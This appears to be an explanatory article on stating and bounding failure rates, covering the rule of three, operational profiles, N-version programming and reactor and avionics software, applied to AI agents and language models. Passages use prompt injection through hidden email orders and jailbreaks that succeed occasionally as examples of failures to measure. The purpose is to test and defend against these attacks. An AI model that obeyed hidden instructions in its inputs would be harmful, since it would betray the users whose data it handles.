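# Probabilistic and deterministic claims about AI system failures, and how failure rates can be bounded

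## What a failure-rate claim says, and how many tests it needs

Engineers who build safety-critical software have long had to state how likely it is to fail, and developers of AI systems now must too. The claim usually concerns one known failure at a time. For example, a language model (a program that generates text in answer to a prompt) might explain how to make a poison, or an AI agent (a language model that acts through software tools) might obey an order that a stranger hid in an email. Developers can't test every future use, so they must base the claim on a sample of tests or on an argument about how the system works.

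Suppose a company worries that the agent handling its email will send a confidential file to an outsider. The developer might say that the agent "fails less than once in a million uses" or that it "cannot fail in this way". These claims commit the developer to quite different things, though a customer could easily find them equally reassuring.

A probabilistic claim states that the failure rate is below a given number, with a given confidence, under given conditions of use. "Less than once in a million uses" is an incomplete claim of this kind because it omits the confidence and the conditions. To complete it, the developer has to define a use (such as one email or one working day), define a failure, and produce test results from which the number follows. One leaked file does not refute the claim, because a rate of one in a million allows for leaks.

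"Cannot fail in this way" is a deterministic claim, meaning that the failure cannot happen as long as listed assumptions hold. For example, the mail server, a separate program, might reject every attachment addressed outside the company. The claim then depends on the server's rule working, nobody having switched it off, and the agent having no other route to the outside. The developer must give the customer the list of assumptions and an argument that covers every possible input. A single leaked file is enough to prove that the argument is wrong or that an assumption has failed.

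In *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*, Ray and Thakkar (2026) distinguish verification from reliability estimation using the failure set, the set of all inputs on which a program goes wrong. Verification checks whether the set is empty, while reliability estimation estimates how much of real use falls inside it. Their example is a terrain warning system in an airliner. If testers find a combination of altitude, descent rate and distance to the ground for which the warning sounds too late, the set is not empty, and the verification question is settled. The testers still don't know the failure rate, because the combination might come up somewhere in the fleet every week or never.

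Deterministic claims also have weaknesses. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that proofs can contain errors, and that a proof applies to a formal description of the product and its surroundings, which may not match the real ones. Confidence in a deterministic claim is therefore a matter of degree, and some reliability engineers express it as a probability of perfection, which is the probability, given the evidence, that a system contains no fault that could cause the failure in question.

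### From a rate to an exposure

A failure rate per use means little without the amount of use. Exposure is the expected number of failures against a given threat in use, or the number of encounters with the threat multiplied by the chance of failure at each. If the email agent reads a million messages a day and one in 10,000 carries a hidden order, it meets 100 such orders a day. If it obeys 1% of them, the exposure is one failure a day. The agent's failure rate is 1% per attack and one in a million per email. Both figures are correct, but a developer who quotes only the per-email rate makes the agent look safer.

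The chance of seeing at least one failure grows with use in a simple way. If each use fails with probability p, it succeeds with probability 1 − p, and n independent uses all succeed with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one failure is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, derived this formula for programs that control aircraft and reactors, and expressed it as a function of time by setting n to the number of inputs per hour times the hours of operation. For the email agent, p is 10⁻⁶ and n is a million a day, so the expected number of failures, np, is one a day. The chance of at least one failure is about 63% on any given day and more than 99.9% over a week.

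Real uses do not all carry the same risk. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gives each query its own probability pᵢ of eliciting the bad behaviour. The chance of at least one failure is then 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ), so small risks still compound. The paper also notes that evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed language models process billions a day. At a billion queries a day, a failure rate of one in a million means a thousand failures daily. Testing can miss such failures because the test queries differ in kind from real ones, but even perfectly typical test queries can miss them if there are too few.

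### The rule of three

If a developer runs n tests and sees no failures, zero is a poor estimate of the failure rate. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* warns surgeons against making this estimate after a series of operations without adverse events. It recommends a rule that the statistician Hanley published in 1983 in *If nothing goes wrong, is everything all right?*

The derivation takes three lines. A system with failure rate p gets through n independent trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Find the rate at which a clean run would be a one-in-twenty event:

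(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.00.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. This result is called the rule of three. After n independent tests without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. The upper confidence bound is the highest failure rate consistent with the test results at the chosen confidence level. After a thousand tests without a failure, the rate could still be as high as 0.3%, which would mean three million failures a day at a billion queries a day.

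The equation can also be solved for the number of failure-free trials that a claim requires. The table lists this number for two confidence levels, along with the number required if exactly one trial fails.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials, no failure, 95% confidence | Trials, no failure, 99% confidence | Trials, one failure, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 459 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 | 4,742 |
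| 10⁻⁴ | about 30,000 | about 46,000 | about 47,400 |
| 10⁻⁶ | about 3 million | about 4.6 million | about 4.7 million |
| 10⁻⁹ | about 3 billion | about 4.6 billion | about 4.7 billion |

Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, give the same multipliers for industrial software: 3 × 10ˣ failure-free runs to bound the failure rate at 10⁻ˣ with 95% confidence, and 4.6 × 10ˣ with 99%. Moving from 95% to 99% confidence therefore takes about 50% more tests, while each tenfold reduction in the failure rate takes ten times as many. At one test per second, the three million tests needed for a rate of 10⁻⁶ at 95% confidence take 35 days, and the three billion needed for 10⁻⁹ take 95 years, though a developer with many copies of the system can run tests in parallel.

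The column for one failure comes from the exact method, also called the Clopper-Pearson bound, which works for any number of failures. After k failures in n trials, the 95% upper bound is the value of p at which the chance of seeing k or fewer failures is 5%. For k = 0, this gives the equation above. For k = 1, the equation is (1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05, and the bound is about 4.7/n. For k = 2, the bound is about 6.3/n.

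Clopper-Pearson intervals can also be two-sided. A two-sided 95% interval leaves 2.5% on each side, which raises the upper bound after n tests without a failure from about 3/n to 3.7/n. Littlewood and Strigini (2022), in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*, argue that safety claims call for the one-sided interval, because a user wants to know whether the rate is low enough and has no interest in proof that it is high. The two-sided interval suits measurement, and *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses it to show the uncertainty in an estimated rate of harmful outputs. Ten failures in 10,000 samples give an estimate of 10⁻³, with a 95% interval from about 4.8 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.8 × 10⁻³.

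The one-failure column can mislead a tester who switches to it after seeing a failure. Suppose the tester plans 299 trials, sees one failure, and continues to 473 to rescue the claim. A system that fails exactly 1% of the time would pass this combined procedure about 7.6% of the time, not 5% as the tester believes. Ray and Thakkar warn that an ordinary interval holds only for a sample size fixed before looking at the data. They instead use confidence sequences, families of intervals that hold at every sample size at once but require somewhat more tests.

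The 95% confidence level means that if the true rate were above 3/n, fewer than one test series in twenty would finish without a failure. That is weaker than saying that the rate is below 3/n with probability 95%. To make the stronger statement, one has to say what one believed before the tests. Littlewood and Strigini worked this out in 1993 for an observer who begins in complete ignorance. After t₀ hours without a failure, such an observer should put the system's chance of surviving another t hours at t₀/(t₀ + t). After a thousand hours without a failure, for example, the chance of surviving another thousand is one in two. They found that the two approaches generally agree to within a factor of ten, unless the observer starts with very strong beliefs, which would need evidence of their own.

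A developer who claims that users should expect fewer than one failure in n uses is claiming a failure rate below 1/n. Supporting that claim at 95% confidence takes about 3n failure-free tests, three times the number of uses it covers. For the email agent, that means three million failure-free tests for one day of use and over a billion for a year. Even if the claim is true, the chance of at least one failure in n uses can be close to 63%. To bring that chance below 5%, the rate must be below about 0.051/n, and showing this at 95% confidence takes about 58n failure-free tests.

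### Four conditions on the tests

Engineers accept this arithmetic but disagree about how often it applies. It requires independent trials with the same chance of failure each time. The tests must follow the operational profile, which is the set of inputs the system receives in real use and how often each occurs. The system must stay unchanged, and the tester must be able to recognise failures reliably.

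Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, argue against assuming a constant chance of failure, because most programs have state, meaning that they remember something between runs. One of their examples is a program that fails on its 65,536th run because its 16-bit counter wraps round to zero after 65,535. After 65,535 clean runs, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about one in 22,000 on the chance of failure per run, but the next run is certain to fail. Another example is a program that mishandles 29 February. If started on 1 March 2016, it would have run for 35,040 hours without a failure by the end of 28 February 2020, and failed the next day. They also deny that running a million copies for an hour each is equivalent to running one copy for a million hours, because some faults take time to appear.

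Littlewood and Strigini call the calendar example a textbook mistake, because anyone testing a program that depends on the date has to sample the dates on which it will run. Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, also replies that the examples break the constraints of the model they are meant to discredit. This logic seems right, but in practice a tester has to suspect that the date matters before sampling it. Ladkin and Littlewood, who defend the statistical approach, illustrate the difficulty with a developer who assured assessors that a program did not depend on GPS signals. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the program soon stopped working properly.

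Independence is a plausible assumption for some systems. A reactor's protection software, for example, may go a year between demands and can start each time from the same initial state. For software that retains more from earlier inputs, Ladkin and Littlewood suggest treating the sequence of inputs between two resets as a single input. This keeps the mathematics valid but shrinks the sample, because a month of operation may then count as one trial. The same applies to an agent that carries memories from task to task.

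If a language model answers one prompt ten thousand times, those trials bound the failure rate for that prompt only. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* reports an experiment in which a second model rewrote each of a set of harmful queries 25 times. Small changes in wording that kept the meaning still altered the probability of a harmful answer, so an estimate for a single query was a poor guide to the tested model's behaviour.

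#### The operational profile

*Guidelines for Statistical Testing* (Strigini and Littlewood, 1997), written for the European Space Agency, defines statistical testing as testing in which a random process produces test cases with the same probabilities as actual use. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) uses a toy example to show how the mix of test cases affects measured accuracy. An image classifier recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. One tester uses 900 cat pictures and 100 dog pictures, and measures an accuracy of 94%. Another reverses the proportions and measures 86%. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so a customer there would see 90.7%. Both testers did careful work, and either could have reached the customer's figure by reweighting the results if they knew the ratio of cats to dogs in Germany.

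Reweighting cannot help with kinds of input that the tests leave out. Suppose a share s of real use consists of inputs of a kind that no test included, and the tests represent the rest faithfully. The tests then bound the failure rate on the rest, but the rate in real use could exceed that bound by up to s. Ladkin and Littlewood point out that some critical software has a debug mode, which a particular combination of inputs switches on and in which the normal function routinely fails. A supplier's operating history will usually contain no use of that mode. If one input in 10,000 at the new site triggers it, the failure rate there is at least 10⁻⁴, however many failure-free hours the history contains.

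From this they conclude that the distribution of inputs in future use has to be identical to the one in the record, not just similar. Taken literally, this demand would rule out almost every real claim. By their own account, a run of an operating system from start-up to shut-down almost never repeats an earlier sequence of inputs. Littlewood and Strigini ask only for a model that represents reality "with acceptable approximation". The share s can help judge what is acceptable, since a mismatch of one input in a thousand hardly affects a claim of 1% but invalidates a claim of 10⁻⁶. The smaller the claimed rate, the more accurately the developer has to know the profile. Usually the developer has only an estimate, and Ray and Thakkar, whose own guarantee assumes an exactly known profile, point out that the final bound should account for the uncertainty in that estimate.

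An adversary breaks this condition. Ordinary users encounter a rare bad input by accident, at the frequency the profile gives it, but an attacker looks for it and sends it on purpose. If one input in a billion makes a system fail, the failure rate is 10⁻⁹ under ordinary use and 1 for an attacker who knows that input. Ladkin and Littlewood point out that an insider who knew the trigger for the debug mode could put the software out of action almost continuously. Daniels and Tudor describe hidden features whose triggers a malicious programmer has chosen and which may stay dormant through years of normal use.

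An attacker also doesn't need an input that works every time. Jones and colleagues sampled many answers to jailbreaks (prompts meant to get round a model's safety training) that looked ineffective, and found that they often had a small probability of success. A prompt that works on average once in a thousand tries gives an attacker with a thousand tries a 63% chance of at least one success. A test against a fixed collection of attacks can bound the success rate of attacks drawn from that collection, but not the success rate of an adaptive attacker, who studies the defence and changes the attack in response.

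#### Changes to the system, and failures that nobody notices

A bound on the failure rate applies only to the version that the developer tested. Daniels and Tudor add that it applies only to the hardware used in the test, and that any change restarts the count unless someone can show that the change does not matter. Suppose one team runs a program for 10,000 hours and sees no failures, while another sees ten failures in the same time and fixes all ten. Neither program has any known faults left, but only the first team can apply the rule of three. The second team has a new program with no failure-free hours, and a repair can introduce a fault worse than the one it removed. Retraining an AI model or rewriting its standing instructions is the same kind of change.

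The last condition is the reliable recognition of failure. Ladkin and Littlewood require perfect detection, with no missed failures and no false alarms. This may be feasible when a valve either opens or stays shut. It is much harder when somebody must decide whether a paragraph is harmful, and with large test sets developers often leave that decision to another language model. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, work out what an imperfect judge does to the result. Write TPR for the share of real failures that the judge flags, and FPR for the share of good answers that it flags by mistake. Then

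measured rate = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × true rate.

If a judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 2%, a model that fails once in a thousand answers will have a measured failure rate of about 2.1%, and about 96 of every 100 flags will be false alarms. Missed failures are more dangerous than false alarms because they make the measured rate too low. If a judge raises no false alarms but catches only half of the failures, n answers without a flag support an upper bound of 6/n on the failure rate, twice the 3/n given by the rule of three.

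Feng and colleagues correct for this by having people label a small sample and estimating the two rates from it. They then widen the margin to allow for error in those estimates. One of their illustrations uses 100 human labels, 10,000 machine labels and a failure threshold of 25%. The method is harder to use when failures are rare. If the true rate is one in a thousand, a random sample of 100 answers will contain no failures about nine times in ten, and such a sample can't be used to estimate how often the judge misses failures. The developer can add known failures to the sample, but must then assume that the judge detects unknown failures just as easily.

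### Repeatable behaviour is not a guarantee

A program is deterministic in the computing sense if it always gives the same output for the same input. Such a program can still have a probability of failure. In real use its inputs arrive in an order that nobody can predict, so its failures occur at random even though the program does nothing at random. The probability of failure is the share of real use made up of inputs on which the program fails. Daniels and Tudor come close to rejecting such probabilities when they write that the reliability of software is either 1 or 0. Butler and Finelli accept that software is either correct or incorrect with respect to its specification and that it does not wear out, but neither point rules out a probability of failure.

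The same holds for language models. If a developer sets a model to always choose its most probable next word, its answers are repeatable as long as the surrounding hardware and software behave consistently. Sending the same prompt a thousand times then counts as only one trial. The model may still fail on a different prompt, and repeatability doesn't help the person who sends that prompt.

A developer can also make a deterministic claim about an unpredictable program. If a program picks its replies at random from an approved list, its developer can claim that it will never send a reply that is not on the list, as long as the code works as written and nobody tampers with the list. Ray and Thakkar treat a randomised program's random seed, the number that fixes all of its random choices, as one more input. A deterministic claim about such a program has to hold for every seed.

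## Flight-control and reactor-protection software: requirements that testing could not reach

Builders of airliners and nuclear power stations reached the limits of testing decades before AI developers did. Under guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, a critical system should have fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per flight hour. An hour is a natural unit for flight-control software because it runs continuously. A reactor's emergency shutdown system is idle most of the time, so engineers state its requirement per demand, meaning per occasion on which it has to act. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) give two examples in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a review of their own work from 20 years earlier. The protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, needed a probability of failure on demand of 10⁻⁷ or better, and the proposed UK EPR reactor needed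 10⁻⁹.

These numbers come from limiting the catastrophic failures expected over a fleet's lifetime. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, imagine 100 aircraft of one type, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, about 10⁷ hours in total. If each aircraft has ten critical systems, and each system can fail catastrophically in ten ways, there are 100 ways to lose an aircraft. At 10⁻⁹ per hour for each, the whole fleet should expect about one such failure in its lifetime, and proportionally more at a higher rate.

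### Waiting for the first failure

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to confirm such a requirement by running the system. They allowed a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ on a ten-hour mission. A system that only just meets this requirement runs for an average of 10¹⁰ hours, or 1.14 million years, before it fails. Testing ten copies at once would cut the expected wait for the first failure to 114,000 years, and testing 10,000 would cut it to 114 years, but fault-tolerant flight computers were so expensive that testers could rarely afford more than ten. One failure would also give only a loose estimate of the failure rate. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that the system meets the requirement would take a total of about 3 × 10¹⁰ hours without a failure.

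The Bayesian formula that Littlewood and Strigini published in the same year leads to the same conclusion. For an observer who starts in ignorance, the chance of failure on a ten-hour flight falls to 10⁻⁹ only after about 10¹⁰ hours without a failure. A failure-free record is weak evidence about a period a million times longer. Prior belief can make up for the missing evidence, but the conclusion then depends almost entirely on that belief. In one of their examples, an observer who wants even odds that the system will last 10⁶ hours, but is prepared to test for only 10³, has to more or less believe the 10⁶ figure before testing starts.

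Butler and Finelli did find an exception. The number of inputs that a tester must try depends on how many inputs the system receives during a mission, and a system that receives few of them needs few tests. If R is the time it takes to test one input, K the number of inputs per hour, t the length of the mission and P the permitted failure probability, then

expected test time ≈ R × K × t / P.

The table keeps the ten-hour mission and the limit of 10⁻⁹, and assumes that each test takes a tenth of a second.

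| Inputs the system receives | Expected test time |
|---|---|
| 10 per second | 1.14 million years |
| 1 per minute | 1,900 years |
| 1 per hour | 31.7 years |
| 1 per day | 1.32 years |
| 1 per month | 16 days |

This does not help flight control, which must take in ten or more inputs a second. Butler and Finelli also thought the lower rows were optimistic, because slower systems usually do more computing per input and somebody has to check each answer. But a reactor protection system belongs near the bottom of the table. Showing a failure probability below 10⁻⁷ per demand with 95% confidence takes about 30 million failure-free demands, or a little under a year at one simulated demand per second. A requirement of 10⁻⁹ takes a hundred times as long, but many machines can run the tests in parallel.

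By 2011 Littlewood and Strigini accepted that cheap computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, but they argued that the doubt now concerned the test harness (the software that generates the demands and imitates the plant) and the oracle (whatever decides if a response was correct). Suppose, for example, that there is one chance in a thousand that the program fails on a kind of demand that the harness never generates, and that this kind makes up 1% of real demands. That possibility alone adds 10⁻³ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁵ to the probability of failure, a hundred times the Sizewell B requirement, and another billion simulated demands would not reduce it.

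### Extrapolating from the bugs already fixed

Programmers usually test software to find and repair faults, and the failure rate falls as they do. A reliability growth model fits a curve to this improvement and extends the curve to the final version. If the curve could be trusted, programmers could use it to estimate the final version's failure rate without testing that version for a million years.

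Butler and Finelli tried this on data that Nagel and Skrivan had collected from six programs. In one of them, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 to 0.00077 between the first bug removed and the sixth. On a logarithmic scale, the points lie roughly on a straight line, with each repair dividing the failure rate by about four. A flight controller that reads ten inputs a second receives 360,000 in a ten-hour mission, so the requirement of 10⁻⁹ per mission becomes about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. The line reaches that rate after 23 repairs. But testers must find the 23rd bug before they can repair it, and the model predicts that it will cause a failure only about once in 10¹⁴ inputs, so finding it would take about 340,000 years at ten inputs a second. For the other five programs, finding the last bug that must be repaired would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

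The calculation is optimistic because it assumes that a line through six points continues for another 17 bugs and that every repair works. Real projects do worse. Littlewood and Strigini followed the testing of a command and control system. After 40 failures, the total test time was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. Testing finds the frequent faults early, so the rare ones remain. In one set of data on large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

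### Why several versions do not multiply

Hardware engineers reach very low failure rates by fitting several components where one would do. N-version programming applies this idea to software. Separate teams each write a version of a program from the same specification, the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority answer.

With three versions, the vote goes wrong when at least two fail on the same input. If each version fails independently with probability p, the probability of this is 3p² − 2p³, or about 3p². For p = 10⁻⁶, that is 3 × 10⁻¹² per run, or about 10⁻⁸ per hour at one run per second. A tester could establish p = 10⁻⁶ for each version in 35 days, so if failures were independent, that much testing would support a claim that otherwise takes tens of thousands of years to test. Butler and Finelli calculate that without independence, the system's probability of failing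 in an hour could be anywhere from zero to about 10⁻².

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a small anti-missile program, which decides from radar reflections whether to launch an interceptor. They were not allowed to discuss the work with each other. Each version had to pass its own set of 200 random acceptance tests, because a single shared set might have filtered out faults that several versions had in common. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on a million random inputs and compared the answers with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

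Six of the 27 versions never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two inputs. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) gives 127 as the number of shared failures expected if the versions failed independently. Chance can't plausibly explain the tenfold excess, because Knight and Leveson's test statistic was 100.51, and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level.

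The shared faults were mistakes that several competent people could make. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles, which gives the wrong answer in borderline cases when the arithmetic has limited precision. More than one forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two orders, giving an angle of either 0 or 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson thought none of the common faults came from ambiguities in the specification.

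Versions of a program written independently will still fail together more often than multiplying their failure rates predicts, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each version independently fails on a random tenth of those and on nothing else. Each version then has a failure rate of 10⁻³, and multiplication predicts that two versions will fail together on one input in a million. They actually fail together on 1% × 10% × 10% of inputs, or one in 10,000, because any input that one version fails on is a hard one, which the other has a 10% chance of failing on too.

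In June 2026, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with coding agents as the programmers (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*). The agents wrote 69 versions to the 1986 specification, 23 each in Pascal, Python and Rust, and 48 passed the acceptance tests. According to Shape of Code, independence predicted 6 joint failures in Pascal, 57 in Python and 6 in Rust, but the actual counts were 426, 424 and 424. The individual versions failed less often than the students' had, but joint failures in Pascal and Rust were about 70 times as common as independence predicted. The similar counts across languages suggest that switching language does little to make the mistakes differ.

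Redundancy still helps. Daniels and Tudor report Hatton's analysis of the 1986 data, which found that a majority vote among three versions was on average five to nine times as reliable as a single version. That improvement is worth having in an aircraft, but it is far smaller than the factor of hundreds or thousands expected from multiplying the versions' failure probabilities. It is also an average from one small problem, so it may not hold for the particular system a regulator has to judge.

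Butler and Finelli show that measuring how often the versions of that particular system fail together, for use in the formula, is as hard as measuring the system's failure rate directly. A voted system fails whenever two versions fail together, so a system that meets 10⁻⁹ must have joint failures rarer than 10⁻⁹. In one of their examples, each version fails at 10⁻⁵ per hour and joint failures occur at 10⁻⁷ per hour. Testers could run the system for 100 years, probably see no joint failure, conclude that the versions are independent, and report a failure rate several hundred times too low.

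Shared faults also undermine a popular way of testing without an oracle, meaning a separate source of correct answers. Some designers proposed running two versions of a program on huge numbers of inputs and counting an answer as correct whenever the two agreed. When both versions make the same mistake, this method counts the wrong answer as correct.

### Good practice, proof and the probability of perfection

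Since the 1980s, aviation regulators have instead accepted software based on how its developers built and checked it, following a series of guidelines known as DO-178. The more dangerous a failure would be, the more reviews, tests and documents the guidelines require. They set no failure rate for software, and the 10⁻⁹ figure excluded software faults. Their drafters had looked for a way to estimate a rate but found no method they trusted, and the current version, DO-178C, warns engineers not to infer a failure rate from the level of care.

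Littlewood and Strigini objected that if the 10⁻⁹ figure came from an analysis of the risk to passengers, it had to cover every cause of a crash, including design faults. They paraphrased the official position as requiring a very low failure probability and then, because nobody could prove that a system met it, certifying the system by "some other, insufficient method". They later reported that some people called this a caricature.

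In their 2011 review, Littlewood and Strigini treat good practice as evidence for a probability of perfection, meaning the probability that a program has no faults, and not for a failure rate below some number. A code review or a proof aims to establish that faults are absent. If the reviewers find nothing, they have grounds for thinking that the program has no faults, but they have not learned how often a missed fault would cause trouble. Littlewood and Strigini criticise standards that mix the two kinds of claim. IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, pairs recommended practices with bands of failure rates, and they found it astonishing that its users still had not agreed on what a developer who follows the practices can claim.

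The two kinds of evidence fit together in one line. A perfect program never fails, so every failure has to come from the case in which the program is imperfect:

P(failure on a demand) = P(imperfect) × P(failure on a demand, given imperfect).

Suppose a team has proved a program correct, and independent assessors leave a 1% chance that something is wrong with the proof or its assumptions. The first factor is then 0.01. To claim a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ per demand, the team still has to show that a faulty version would fail no more than once in ten million demands. The proof has made the testing problem a hundred times easier but has not removed it. Without evidence about the second factor, the team can safely assume only that it is 1, so it can claim only a failure probability of at most 1% per demand. Littlewood and Strigini similarly point out that someone who knows a proof is wrong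 still doesn't know whether the true failure rate is high or low.

For a fleet that will fly for decades, a modest probability of perfection can be worth more than a very low failure rate. A program with a 99% chance of perfection has at least a 99% chance of never failing, however many demands it meets. If all we know about a program is that it fails on average once in a million demands, it has a 63% chance of failing at least once in the next million. The drawback is that every aircraft runs the same program, so if the proof is wrong, they all carry the same fault.

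Littlewood and Rushby consider probabilities of imperfection between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ credible for simple, heavily analysed software, but they concede that nobody has experience in assessing them. A developer's track record gives weak support for such figures. Starting from ignorance, an observer who has seen n successes in n projects should put the chance of another success at (n + 1)/(n + 2), so it takes 98 perfect programs in a row to reduce the probability that the next one is imperfect to 1%. *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system* looks for better ways to use the operating record of earlier, similar systems. The most useful statistic would be how often proved properties turn out to be false, and in 2011 Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was collecting it.

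A perfect program must also do more than meet its specification. Daniels and Tudor list accidents in which the software did what its requirements specified. In Warsaw in 1993, an Airbus A320 ran off the runway, partly because its software was required to hold back the ground spoilers and reverse thrust until both main landing gear struts registered the aircraft's weight. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, the software was following a requirement when it pushed the nose fully down after a sensor failed. Proving that either program met its requirements would not have shown that it was safe. For this reason, Littlewood and Rushby define a perfect program as one that never causes a critical failure of the system, regardless of its specification.

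### One tested channel and one simple channel

Reactor designers could reduce their dependence on any one program. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidelines that did not allow anyone to assume a failure probability below 10⁻⁴ per demand for safety-critical software. A plant that needed a lower probability had to use separate protection systems to reach it. Sizewell B has two protection systems, and either can shut the reactor down. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of code, too many to claim that it has no faults, so it was required only to achieve a failure probability of 10⁻³ per demand. Littlewood and Strigini report that statistical testing eventually showed with high confidence that it met this requirement. The secondary system does much less and is hard-wired, so it does not depend on software.

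Because of Knight and Leveson's result, the failure rates of the two systems cannot simply be multiplied to get the probability that both fail. Littlewood and Rushby showed that one can instead multiply p_A, the probability that the complex channel A fails on a random demand, by p_B, the probability that the simple channel B is imperfect. If B is perfect, the reactor always shuts down. If B is imperfect, the worst case is that it fails every time A does. Under that assumption, the reactor fails to shut down only when B is imperfect and A fails on that demand.

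The difference from two ordinary versions is that B's imperfection is a fixed fact about B. It is the same on easy demands and hard ones, so it does not make A any more likely to fail on a particular demand. The probabilities therefore multiply:

P(system fails on a demand) ≤ p_A × p_B.

Nobody knows p_A and p_B exactly, and an assessor's beliefs about them may be linked. If channel A fails in testing because its developers misunderstood what the reactor needs, the assessor should worry that the designers of B misunderstood it too. Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by setting aside a probability C that something common to both channels is wrong, and assuming that in this case both are certain to fail. If P_A and P_B are the assessor's probabilities for the two channels when nothing of the kind has happened, then

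P(system fails on a demand) ≤ C + (1 − C) × P_A × P_B.

The first row of the table is their own example. The second comes from *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, which explains the argument plainly for engineers. The last two show the formula's results for the most favourable channel values that Littlewood and Rushby think plausible.

| Common doubt C | Channel A fails, P_A | Channel B imperfect, P_B | Bound on system failure per demand |
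|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻² | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ | 1.001 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ |

The first row gives a respectable result from modest assumptions. A few thousand failure-free demands support the figure for channel A, and 1% is a reasonable level of doubt about a simple device. Yet the bound is 200 times too high for Sizewell B and 20,000 times too high for the UK EPR. Better channels hardly lower it, because C dominates from the second row on. The value of 10⁻⁵ for C comes from British nuclear assessors' recommended limit on claims about common-cause faults, not from measurement. The limit is based on the view that some doubt about the top-level requirements will always remain. Littlewood and Rushby think that an assessor might justify 10⁻⁷ for genuine common causes, but that would equal the whole Sizewell B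 allowance, leaving no room for failures of the channels themselves.

The paper illustrates C with an incident from February 2005, when two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because their fuel tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled the fuel transfer, and the one that the system rated healthier could not send its commands. A separate device monitored the fuel levels, but the warning computer ignored its alarm unless both fuel computers had failed. The designers had built the same mistaken idea of a healthy computer into both the control system and its backup. Proving that each component met its own requirements would not have exposed the mistake.

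Littlewood and Povyakalo later found a way to avoid fixing C in advance, which Littlewood and Rushby summarise as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". An assessor who is 95% confident that p_A is below 10⁻⁴, and 90% confident that p_B is below 10⁻⁴, can be 85% confident that the system's failure probability is below 10⁻⁸. The two beliefs need not be independent. But this leaves a 15% chance that the claim is false and sets no limit on the failure probability in that case, so it isn't clear that a regulator should prefer it to a firm figure of 2 × 10⁻⁵.

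Because either channel can shut the reactor down, adding the second also increases the chance of an unnecessary shutdown, which costs money and may carry risks of its own. An aircraft may have no safe state to shut down to. Burns and Littlewood, in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*, adapt the argument to continuous control such as fly-by-wire, using a failure rate per hour instead of a probability of failure per demand. They cover only one kind of failure, a computation that finishes too late, and assume that the rest of the safety case is sound.

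### Whether statistics apply to software at all

Some practising engineers reject the whole approach. In *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*, a mailing-list discussion from 2015, Tudor says that software does not have a reliability. Besides raising objections about memory and changing conditions, Daniels and Tudor propose an alternative to statistics, which is to write better requirements and prove that programs meet them. In a trial on car software, a formal verification tool from Tudor's own company found all 48 errors that the organisers had planted, and one that they had not, in 60–80% less time than the other methods. Human reviewers also found the 48 planted errors, so the trial is better evidence of the tool's speed than of its thoroughness.

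Their stronger evidence is the service record. They write that over nearly 30 years, no airliner in passenger service was destroyed because software developed to DO-178B or its successor failed to implement its requirements. They conclude that meeting the guidelines has been enough.

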